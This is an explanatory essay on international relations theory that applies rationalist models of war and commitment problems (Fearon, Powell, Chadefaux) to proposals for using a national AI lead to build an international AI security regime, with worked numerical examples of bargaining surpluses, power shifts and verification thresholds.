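# Commitment problems under shifting power and the use of an AI lead to build international security regimes

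## Why a lead in AI does not by itself produce an agreement

A state that is ahead in a powerful technology can try to use its lead to set rules for everyone else. The United States did something like this with nuclear energy. It offered other countries help with peaceful uses, and in return they joined a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, backed by American military power. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now recommend that the state with the most capable AI systems, at present the United States, use the months or years before others catch up to bring dangerous AI work under international rules. A *lead-based regime* is an arrangement of limits, inspection and enforcement that a state sets up while it holds a technological lead. The *leader* is the state now ahead, and the *rival* is the state behind it, which in nearly all of this literature is China.

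A lead in AI may be enough to get a rival with no better option to sign on the leader's terms, but the agreement then has to hold for years, and relative power may change a good deal in that time. The leader may no longer need to keep its promises if it pulls further ahead, and a rival that expects to catch up has little reason to accept rules that would keep it behind. Both problems can arise even when everyone acts sensibly and in good faith, and theorists of war worked out why well before anyone applied their reasoning to AI.

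### The regime and its proponents

Limits on training are the core of most proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would cap the scale of training runs, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model), and would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that do the computing. The plan emphasises verification because the parties do not trust each other. The United States and China would lead the coalition together, so the plan does not depend on either country having a lead in AI, but a leading country acting alone would need much the same limits and checks. It would probably also need domestic rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that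 the United States require outside testing of the largest models and give the government the power to block those that fail.

A second component is defence against AI systems that escape control or serve hostile people. The engineer Eric Drexler gave the fullest early sketch of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could arrive as a growing set of services, each with a bounded task, which could include developing further services, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. A society with such services could prepare for rogue agents before any appeared. Its designers would run simulated contests that resolved every uncertainty about technique in the attackers' favour but gave defenders far greater resources. They would then deploy the winning defences, together with physical surveillance and enforcement. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence: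 LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler stressed that dangerous superintelligent agents might emerge easily and perhaps unavoidably, which makes defence hard to leave out.

In Drexler's sketch, a prepared world has a head start over later rogue agents. Drexler asked how the most powerful states would come to want such a world, but left the question open. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed an answer in which one side has the head start. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he dismissed a safety treaty between close competitors as fanciful. If a few months' advantage could be decisive, each party would be tempted to break out of the treaty with a secret crash programme, and each would fear that the other was about to. He argued that the United States and its allies should therefore first secure a lead of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer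 China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules. He expected adversaries to accept because "their only option is to come to the table".

Amodei proposed a related plan in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which called for an "entente" of democracies. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the Journal of Political Risk, quotes the essay as calling military superiority through AI "the stick" and a share in AI's benefits "the carrot". The coalition would offer those benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and harms American security, whatever one's political preferences.

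By 2026 the idea had moved from essays into policy documents. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that extending the American lead over China would provide time to manage the risks and leverage in international negotiations. In July 2026, over 1,300 people working at the leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to develop, together with other countries, the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later called for Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification.

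Leverage affects the terms of an agreement. Whether the parties reach one at all, and keep it, is a separate matter.

### Why bargaining should succeed

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of the underlying puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, and both sides know this before they start. They could agree at once on something close to the settlement a war would eventually produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon argued that the familiar explanations for war overlook this. The lack of a world government to prevent war, or a state's expectation of gaining more than it lost, explains why fighting might look attractive, but not why the two sides failed to find a settlement that both preferred.

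Suppose that two states bargain once over something worth 1 in total, that fighting would destroy 20 per cent of it, and that the stronger state would win with probability 0.7. Robert Powell, whose work extends Fearon's, writes the value of fighting as *p*(1 − *d*) in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where *p* is a side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that fighting destroys. Fighting therefore gives the stronger state an expected 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the weaker one 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. These are their *fallback values*, what each can secure by using its power instead of agreeing. They add up to 0.80, which leaves a *bargaining surplus* of 0.20. Any division that gives the stronger state more than 0.56 but less than 0.76 leaves both better off than a fight.

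Powell points out that buying off an opponent is always better than fighting it, however much the opponent demands, so long as fighting costs something and each side knows what the other would settle for. If the weaker state concedes exactly 0.56, it keeps 0.44, which is nearly twice what it could expect from fighting.

The same arithmetic for a smaller and a larger lead gives the following.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's fallback value | Rival's fallback value | Bargaining surplus |
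|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A larger lead gets the leader better terms but does not change the surplus, which is the total gain both sides would share from an agreement. On this simple picture, a state with overwhelming superiority should find it no easier to reach an agreement than a state with none.

The result rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently; leaders do not enjoy gambling; and the thing in dispute is divisible. The last might not hold for the position of being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which nobody can share. Fearon doubts that indivisible issues cause many wars, because states can offer money, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, link one dispute to another, or in principle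 draw lots. Powell argues that even when a prize cannot be divided, there are bargains both sides prefer to war, but that they are hard to keep because whoever lost the draw could still fight.

### Hidden information and unenforceable promises

Fearon finds two convincing answers to the puzzle. One is private information. Suppose that in the example the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while the rival, knowing something about its forces that the leader does not, puts its own chance at 0.6. The leader will refuse anything below 0.56 and the rival anything below 0.48. These minimums add up to 1.04, but the thing they are dividing is worth only 1, so no offer can satisfy both.

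Two states that disagree about their relative strength could share what they know, but each has a reason to mislead. A state that looks stronger gets better terms, and a state that reveals the source of its strength may lose it. Fearon's example is Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they conceded little. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan could not convince Russia just by announcing that its army was good, and explaining its war plan would have helped Russia defeat it. Similarly, a government that proved what its secret AI models could do might also show its rival how to match or resist them.

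Fearon's other answer is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from an agreement, but at least one will later have reason to break it and nobody can make that side comply. Better information does not solve the problem, because it arises even between states that understand each other perfectly. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They could agree to leave each other alone if there were an effective sheriff in town, but without one, neither can believe the other's promise. Expecting to meet again does not help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly will be dead and unable to retaliate.

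A domestic court can enforce a contract because the government behind it has more force than either litigant. No such body stands above the United States and China, and each can veto enforcement measures in the United Nations Security Council. Their treaties last as long as each party prefers compliance to the alternatives, given how the others would respond. A treaty can help by defining violations and making them easier to see, but it cannot force the parties to comply.

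The commitment problem that matters most for AI comes from changes in relative power. A rising side can promise not to exploit its future strength, but both sides know that it will be able to demand more once it is strong. The declining side may therefore prefer to act while it still can. In Fearon's account, it does so because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack. Not every shift is dangerous, and Powell later showed that agreement fails when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus.

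Under Aschenbrenner's deal, the rival gives up the race in return for a guarantee of noninterference. The rival will need that guarantee most when the leader's superiority is complete, which is also when the leader will have the least need to honour it. If the lead grows into a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so, nothing outside the leader's own government would hold it to its word. Whether AI could confer such an advantage against nuclear powers is disputed. The leader may be entirely sincere when it signs, but that gives the rival little assurance because the next government may want something else. This is the first difficulty in using a lead to secure an agreement, and it gets worse as the leader's superiority grows.

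The second difficulty is that the rival may expect to catch up. A rival with a fallback value of 0.24 today could secure 0.40 at parity. Rules that froze the present balance would require it to give up that gain permanently, and a leader that regards favourable rules as its reward for being ahead is unlikely to compensate it fully. If the rules instead let the rival keep growing, the leader can no longer rely on the rival's promise to keep them. The two governments may also disagree about whether the AI gap will grow or shrink, in which case a negotiator has to answer both objections.

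### What happens when bargaining fails

Fearon and Powell write about war, but their arithmetic applies to any wasteful use of power in place of an agreement. With AI, the more likely uses are less dramatic than war.

Both states may race instead of reaching an agreement. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences grow as systems become more capable. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, agrees that a close one is dangerous, because a two-month lead would leave no margin to pause for safety work. Racing also may not prevent war indefinitely. Powell describes a separate route to conflict in which the cost of permanently arming against a threat comes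 to exceed the expected cost of trying to remove it.

Sabotage takes fewer resources than war and is easier to deny. A state that is falling behind could attack the leader's data centres through computer networks, or target its equipment and staff. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, lists the threat of retaliation as one way to deter such attacks, but the threat is much weaker if the victim cannot establish who was responsible. Fear of sabotage also gives both sides a reason to hide their programmes, which brings back the information problem. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about who can do what, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. But states in a close race have strong reasons not to be open.

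Finally, the governments may sign an agreement that changes very little. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike that real inspection would expose a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, an arrangement that would require less access than a general treaty. Governments that refused intrusive inspection could still announce limits on training and then continue whatever work they could conceal. Such a treaty might even do harm. Aschenbrenner cites the naval limits after the First World War as a case where disarmament amid rapid technical change made the balance less stable.

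## How a shift in power can make every agreement fail

If two states bargain only once and each knows how strong the other is, they can always find a division that both prefer to war. If they must keep bargaining while power shifts from one to the other, there may be no such division that both will keep to. One of them may then choose a *preventive attack*, using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Fearon modelled this problem in 1995. Powell found a general condition under which the bargaining must fail in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) and applied it to war in 2006.

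### Bargaining over a stream of benefits

Suppose two states share something that produces benefits worth 1 in every round, indefinitely. It could be territory, trade, or the economic and military value of advanced AI. Both states prefer benefits sooner. With a *discount factor* (δ) of 0.95, a benefit next round is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

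In each round, the two states can agree on how to divide that round's benefits, or either can fight. A fight permanently settles the matter, and the winner takes the entire stream of benefits, less the fraction that the fighting destroys. The states can also make promises about later rounds, but no court or outside power will enforce them, so each state will decide when the time comes whether to keep its promises. Both states know the odds of winning, the costs of fighting, and how the odds are about to change.

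Suppose one side is rising, either a leader pulling further ahead or a rival catching up. Its chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and 0.6 from the next round onwards, and fighting destroys 20 per cent of the stream, which is worth 20. If the declining side fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2. The rising side's fallback value is 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 today, but it will be 9.6 next round.

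The length of a round depends on how quickly the states can renegotiate. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that for every agreement to fail, the advantage has to pass from one side to the other before they can negotiate again. If the shift were slow enough for them to adjust along the way, the rising side could extract a series of small concessions and avoid war. With AI, a round might be the time between two summits, during which one country's systems could improve a great deal.

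### The most the rising side can offer

The rising side wants to avoid a war today because it would probably lose. It can offer all of the current round's benefits, which are worth 1, and promise a share of later benefits. But after the shift it will be able to secure 9.6 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. The benefits from the next round onwards will be worth 20 at that time, so it can credibly give away at most 10.4, which is worth 9.88 today after discounting. Its best possible offer is therefore worth 10.88, and the declining side fights because it can get 11.2 by doing so.

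Both sides would have done better under a permanent split that gave the declining side 60 per cent of each round's benefits. That split is worth 12 to the declining side and 8 to the rising side, compared with the 11.2 and 4.8 they can expect from war. But the declining side knows from the start that the rising side would insist on at least 48 per cent instead of 40 once its chance of winning had reached 0.6, because it could get that much by fighting.

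The shortfall is 0.32, less than a third of one round's benefits. If the rising side could borrow that much against its future income and hand it over at once, it would cover the shortfall. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell mentions capital markets and foreign aid as possible sources of the money.

A smaller shift would also leave room for peace. If the rising side's chance of winning goes up only to 0.5, that side can secure 8 next round instead of 9.6. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.95 × (20 − 8) = 12.4 to the declining side, which is more than 11.2.

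### The inefficiency condition

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write *B* for the value of the whole stream, *D*₀ for the declining side's fallback value now, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ for the rising side's fallback values now and next round. The most that the declining side can get by waiting is today's benefit plus the discounted part of the future that the rising side will be unable to take, or 1 + δ(*B* − *R*₁). Agreement is impossible if

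*D*₀ > 1 + δ(*B* − *R*₁).

The whole stream consists of today's benefit and the discounted stream that begins next round, so 1 + δ*B* is equal to *B*. The inequality therefore simplifies to *D*₀ + δ*R*₁ > *B*. In other words, what the declining side can take today and what the rising side can take tomorrow add up to more than there is. In the example, the claims come to 11.2 + 9.12 = 20.32, and there is only 20 to divide. Subtracting both current fallback values from each side gives what Powell calls the *inefficiency condition*:

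δ*R*₁ − *R*₀ > *B* − (*R*₀ + *D*₀).

The left side is the shift in power, measured as the rising side's discounted fallback value next round minus its fallback value this round. The right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example, fighting would destroy 20 per cent of 20, so the surplus is 4.

| | Chance of winning rises to 0.5 | Chance of winning rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining side's value of fighting now | 11.2 | 11.2 |
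| Most it can get by waiting | 12.4 | 10.88 |
| Shift in power | 2.8 | 4.32 |
| Bargaining surplus | 4 | 4 |

The condition cannot hold if the balance of power never changes. Powell uses this to explain why cooperation is easier in a contest that repeats unchanged. In such a contest, two states that care enough about the future can always sustain some efficient agreement, because neither expects to become strong enough to demand better terms.

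When the condition holds, no agreement can survive, however the two sides bargain. Peace may still fail when the condition does not hold, depending on who gets the surplus. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers and keeps everything above the rising side's fallback value, which partly offsets its loss of power. In his later handbook chapter, the rising side makes the offers, and the declining side gets only its own fallback value in each round. Under those rules even the smaller shift in the table leads to war, because the declining side could count on only 8 after the first round, which makes waiting worth 8.6. With the same numbers, a rise from 0.30 to just 0.33 would be enough to cause war. The rising side also sets the terms in Fearon's original model, where patient states may fight over quite small shifts. A leader that is pulling ahead and expects to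 dictate the rules later is therefore less able to reassure its rival than one that expects to negotiate them.

### How large the shift has to be

For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the inefficiency condition reduces to a simple rule. Agreement fails if the change in the chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of benefits that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that the war destroys:

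shift × (1 − loss) > loss.

If fighting destroys 20 per cent of the benefits, the shift has to exceed 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For the less patient states in the example, it has to exceed about 0.28. If fighting destroyed only 5 per cent, a shift of little more than 0.05 would be enough. If it destroyed half or more, no shift could be large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 1. Ways of using power that destroy little are therefore the most dangerous in this model, which is one reason to take sabotage seriously even if war between the same two states seems out of the question.

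The rule also assumes that fighting will be as destructive later as it is now. A decisive strategic advantage might change that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. If the rising side could then take everything without any loss, its fallback value would be the full 20, and it could not credibly promise anything beyond the current round. Waiting would be worth 1 to the declining side. With the 20 per cent loss from fighting, that side would do better by fighting at once even if its chance of winning were only 7 per cent. A more destructive war would be harder to justify, but the declining side would still have almost nothing to gain from a promise.

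### Gradual shifts

Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a long series of gradual shifts can cause a preventive war even if no single shift exceeds the surplus, because the declining side looks ahead to where the whole series leads. Slow change may therefore be unsafe, although Powell's comparison of one round with the next suggests otherwise.

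Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes up by 0.1 a round, from 0.3 to 0.7 over four rounds. No single step comes close to meeting the inefficiency condition. But after the fourth step, the rising side can secure 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2, which is worth about 9.12 today. Even if the declining side received all the benefits until then, it could expect at most 20 − 9.12 = 10.88, so it would again prefer the 11.2 from fighting now. Fighting after one round of peace would be worth only 10.12, so the declining side has no reason to delay the attack.

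If the rise were 0.05 a round, peace would remain possible however long the rise continued, because the shift would become large only after so many rounds that it would matter little today. Whether peace is possible depends on how fast power shifts compared with how heavily the states discount the future. A government that thinks decades ahead could see a reason for preventive war where one that thinks only to the next election would not.

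### First-strike advantages

A state may also do better in a war if it attacks first. Powell argues that this advantage works through the same mechanism, even when neither state is growing stronger. A state that chooses to negotiate gives up its chance to strike first and leaves that chance to its opponent, so the decision to talk shifts power towards the opponent.

Suppose two evenly matched states each have a 0.65 chance of winning if they strike first and a 0.35 chance if the other does. As before, fighting destroys 20 per cent of the total. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total to either state, so each would need at least 52 per cent to leave the other alone, and no division can give both that much. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, each would need 48 per cent, and any split that gave each state between 48 and 52 per cent would hold. For patient states the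 threshold is again 0.25, but here it applies to the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first, rather than to the shift in power over time.

Fearon distinguishes this from two other things that people call an offensive advantage. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, there is less room for agreement, but no commitment problem arises. If technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, war may even become less attractive, because states that care most about survival have more to fear. If sabotaging an AI programme took few resources, the range of possible deals would narrow. But sabotage would create a first-strike problem only if striking first improved the attacker's chances in the wider contest, for example by disabling the systems that its victim would have used to retaliate.

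Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every agreement by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks such advantages more plausibly leave fewer workable agreements, which makes other problems, such as bluffing or a dispute over something hard to divide, more likely to end in war.

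### Why goodwill and full information do not help

In the model, an agreement can fail even when neither side is aggressive or misjudges the other. The declining side distrusts the promise because the rising side will later be in a position to demand more. In the example, the rising side can break its word without invading anyone, just by asking for 48 per cent of the benefits when the old agreement gave it 40. Most governments would consider that a reasonable request from a country that had become twice as strong.

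Germany and Austria-Hungary faced a similar problem before the First World War. Their leaders feared Russia's growing military power, even if Russia never attacked them, because a stronger Russia could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and so threaten the stability of the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but Fearon argues that such a promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing, since Austria would later have had to accept a more assertive Russian policy. He does not think this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear mainly made them more willing to risk war.

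The declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands, the rising side would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining side would have no need to attack now. But both sides know that when those demands came, the declining side would do better to give in than to fight.

More information can even make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew certain that it could not accept his demands. Civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance alone. About a quarter of them last at least ten years, and Fearon has argued that by then each side usually has an accurate idea of what the other can do.

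This limits what some technical remedies could achieve. The LessWrong post suggests that AI might greatly improve lie detection, giving states more confidence that foreign leaders intend to follow the treaties they sign. Lie detection could expose a leader who was planning to cheat, but it could not show what that leader, or a successor, would want after the balance of power had changed.

The rising side can make an agreement possible by giving up some of its future strength in advance. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that had gained territory would let others gain too, which reduced their reason to attack it. But a concession over the sources of power may itself produce the shift that the declining side fears.

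### How well the assumptions fit AI

Both models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows what can happen without that assumption. Suppose that a government has an even chance of staying in office if it accepts a settlement, and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. Whoever is in office keeps four fifths of the country's resources and gives the rest to the opposition. If the country would win the war with probability 0.7 and fighting destroys 20 per cent of the total, the government will refuse any settlement that gives its country less than about 83 per cent, but the other state will concede at most 76 per cent. War follows because of the shift in power between the government and its domestic opponents, even though the balance between the two countries has not changed and both would be better off with a deal.

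The basic model's assumption that each state is a single actor is doubtful for AI. Private companies build the leading American systems, and a company that would lose its position under an agreement has reason to oppose it even if the country would gain. Such opposition makes agreement harder than the model implies.

The assumption that both sides know the coming shift is at least as doubtful, but relaxing it may make peace more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, models states that have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Powell's general condition helps explain why, because it depends on the expected shift. In the example, if the rising side's chance of winning might either jump from 0.3 to 0.6 or stay at 0.3, the declining side has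 to be about 93 per cent sure of the jump before agreement becomes impossible.

That reassurance largely disappears if the jump might be to complete and costless dominance. A probability of about 30 per cent would then be enough, because the declining side would have so much more to lose. For AI, an unlikely but extreme shift may therefore matter more than the most likely one. A government that expected only modest changes in the balance of power could still have a motive to act preventively if it saw a serious chance that a rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

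The assumption that a war settles everything is also questionable. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and find that 67 (64 per cent) ended before either side had won a total military victory. They ask how a shift in power can have caused a war that ended with both states intact and the shift presumably still under way. In their model, war is a series of destructive battles with chances to negotiate between them. A large and rapid shift is no longer enough to cause war, because states can keep the peace if each can credibly threaten to fight on long enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable. But both want to stop fighting as soon as possible, which makes the threat less credible. Fighting may eventually restore its credibility by destroying so much that there is little left to gain from continuing. By then, both sides may be worse off than if they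 had conceded everything at the start.

An attack on an AI programme would be especially unlikely to settle the dispute permanently. Destroying data centres might delay a rival by months or years, but its researchers would still know how to build the systems. The value of 11.2 in the example depends on securing a share of every future round. An attack that only delayed the rival would be worth less, and the declining side would have to consider how the rival would behave once it had rebuilt.

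The example holds the total benefits fixed, but AI may greatly increase them. This growth can make agreement harder. Suppose that the benefits triple from the second round onwards whether or not there is a war. Fighting now is then worth 32.48 to the declining side and waiting is worth at most 30.64, so the gap grows from 0.32 to 1.84. The rising side can hand over today's benefits without asking for trust, but these are now a smaller part of what is at stake. Powell finds something similar in his handbook chapter, where fighting is more likely in rounds when there is little to share. If war would prevent the growth, for instance by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, there would be ample room for a deal, because fighting would still be worth 11.2 while waiting could be worth as much as 48.88.

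The historical evidence does not settle how often shifts in power cause wars in this way. Powell thinks the strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to change. Losing a few seats can shift a lot of power overnight. He suspects that differences in economic growth between countries have been too small to shift so much power so quickly, and he notes that a country can offset part of a shift by spending more on its own power. Power can shift faster when a third country changes sides. In a random sample of 30 civil wars, Fearon and David Laitin found that changes in foreign support often accompanied the end of the fighting, and that most of these changes did not result from events in the war.

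## Why a rising rival refuses to fix its inferiority, and when it accepts

In the models described so far, power shifts on its own, and the two sides bargain only over benefits. But governments decide how many warships or data centres to build, so they could agree to build fewer. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising side does not offer to limit its rise when that rise is about to provoke an attack.

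### Agreeing to rise less

Chadefaux's model has two rounds. In each, one state proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts or goes to war. If the proposer's chance of winning will more than double between the rounds, neither state can prevent this, and both care equally about the two rounds, the other state fights immediately. Chadefaux then lets the states also negotiate over military resources, which determine who would win in the next round. War never occurs in this version, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. A state that hands over some of its resources will be weaker in the second round and will demand less, so the other state doesn't have to trust its promises.

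In the example from the previous section, the rising side's chance of winning was about to go from 0.3 to 0.6. The declining side attacked because fighting was worth 11.2 to it and waiting at most 10.88. If the rising side agreed to stop at 0.57, waiting could be worth up to 11.34, and the declining side would no longer gain by attacking. The rising side would keep about 8.66, compared with the 4.8 it could expect if attacked, so it would be much better off giving up 0.03 of its future chance of winning.

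States have made such bargains. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel industries, on which any war effort would depend, under a common authority that could fine violators. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a government that expects an arms build-up to cause trouble may never begin one, and historians would then have no negotiation to find.

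If Chadefaux is right, a shift in power alone does not explain why an agreement fails. Something must also prevent the two sides from negotiating over power itself, or make such a deal too burdensome.

### Obstacles to limiting AI power

A state cannot hand over some sources of power, such as what its researchers know. Chadefaux does not think this matters much in practice, because knowledge and morale count mainly in combination with material resources, which a state can limit to lower its power. For AI, the specialised chips that train and run the models are a suitable resource to limit. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed cap on chips would not hold a state's power constant. The cap would have to tighten over time or be combined with limits on some of the research.

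The chips and models that strengthen an army also serve businesses and scientists, whereas a country can scrap a battleship without losing any factories or hospitals. Limiting only the military use of AI is therefore difficult, and a general cap would slow the rising side's economic growth. Chadefaux shows that war can occur when the same asset provides both benefits and power, if the two states value the future differently. A rising side that cares mostly about the present will refuse to give up enough now to keep the declining side secure later.

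Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States pulling further ahead of China would fit that description. But he warns that this is only a conjecture, because nobody can observe how much governments discount the future.

A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against others. Suppose state B has a 0.6 chance of defeating a declining neighbour, C, and must afterwards bargain with a third state, A. A's chance of beating B will be 0.3 if B defeats C, 0.9 if B loses, and 0.8 if B instead gives C enough to keep the peace. Fighting C leaves A with an average chance of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the concession raises A's chance by 0.26 compared with fighting. In Chadefaux's model, patient states will then go to war unless B and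 C's combined losses from fighting exceed about a quarter of one round's benefits. The model leaves out alliances, which could change the result.

China would face this problem if a limit that reassured the United States left it weaker against India or Japan. The United States would worry in the same way about any country outside the agreement. Bringing those countries under the same limits would help, although each could then ask for something in return.

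Domestic politics can block a deal that suits both countries. Military power brings prestige, and a leader who trades some of it away may look like a traitor. The next leader may also value weapons for their own sake and abandon the agreed schedule of reductions. A president who accepted second place in AI could face the same accusation and could not bind a successor.

### When a concession changes the balance

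A rival may ask for more of an asset that will make it stronger, such as advanced chips. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this with territory. In every round, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. The territory each state holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. Fearon finds that the states never fight, provided that small changes in territory produce only small changes in the odds of winning, even though each concession leads to further demands.

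The first state takes a little at a time. Suppose that its chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that the other state would suffer a loss of 4 from fighting, and that both discount the future at 0.95 a round. The first state can then take 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 of the territory in each round. If territory had no effect on power, the first state could take 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 at once. The other state resists harder when its future strength is at stake, but it cannot credibly threaten war over 1% of the territory. In this example, the demands continue until the other state has nothing left.

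Whether concessions must end that way depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning a war. If small additions near parity change the odds only slightly, bargaining tends towards a rough balance. If they change the odds a great deal, the state that starts ahead eventually gets almost everything. AI could resemble the second case if better systems sped up the development of still better ones. Small concessions would avoid a war, but a weaker state could foresee losing almost everything and would have little reason to welcome them.

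A sudden jump in one state's odds of winning a war can cause bargaining to fail. In Fearon's example, a state that gains a foothold on the far bank of a river may become much stronger, and both sides know that it will then demand more. The other state may therefore prefer to fight before conceding anything. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough.

Powell corrected this result. Fearon had assumed that war destroys a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with the benefits of a long future. If war destroys a fixed fraction of all benefits, the jump must be at least loss/(1 − loss) to cause war, or 0.25 when fighting destroys 20 per cent, the same threshold as for a shift that nobody chose. But the correction holds only if the side making the concession also sets the terms, because it then keeps the gains from peace and can accept a larger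 setback. If the side demanding more sets the terms, even a small jump can lead to war.

A leader might therefore let a rival have somewhat more computing power each year, but refuse the increase that it thinks would let the rival automate AI research. Because neither government knows exactly how much computing power that would take, a cautious leader could refuse increases that would still leave the rival well short of it.

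### What the other side can detect

Any agreement by a state to limit its rise depends on whether the other side would notice cheating. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose, rather than from economic growth. If everyone can see those investments, peace prevails because the threat of a preventive attack deters a state from making them. If a state can hide them, it may try to complete them before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even if the state has kept its word.

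The example shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose the rising side agrees to keep its chance of winning at 0.3 in return for 40 per cent of the benefits, which is worth 8. It then considers a secret build-up that would raise its chance to 0.6. If the declining side discovers this in time, it will attack, leaving the rising side with an expected 4.8. If the build-up goes undetected, the rising side gets 0.4 this round and can secure 9.6 from the next round onward, which together are worth 9.52 today. Cheating is the better choice unless the chance of detection is above about 32 per cent. If the rising side could dictate terms once it was stronger, successful cheating would be worth 13.32, and the chance of detection would have to be above about 62 per cent.

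Detection has to come before the new capability is usable. A large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, but a better training method or a stolen copy of a model might leave no sign until it was in use. Inspections would improve the odds of detection but would also expose secrets.

Suspicion is more dangerous when a rival's power could jump further, because even a modest chance that the rival will reach complete dominance can rule out an agreement. Verification of a limit on AI might therefore have to provide strong evidence that the rival is not cheating, as well as a fair chance of catching it if it is.

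### The price of second place

A rival that agrees to stay behind gives up the better terms it could have demanded later. It will therefore agree only if the deal offers it at least as much as it could expect from refusing.

Suppose that the rival's chance of winning is 0.3 today and will be 0.5 from the next round if nothing stops it. It now receives 24 per cent of the benefits, exactly its fallback value. If it refuses a limit and catches up, it gets 0.24 this round and can secure a total of 8 from the next round onward. After discounting, refusal is worth 7.84. A permanent limit would have to give the rival 39 per cent of the benefits to match that, even though its power under the limit would never entitle it to more than 24 per cent. The required share falls if refusal might bring an immediate attack.

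| What the rival expects if it refuses | Value of refusing | Share it needs under a permanent limit |
|---|---|---|
| It catches up without interference | 7.84 | 39% |
| An even chance that the leader attacks at once | 6.32 | 32% |
| The leader certainly attacks at once | 4.80 | 24% |

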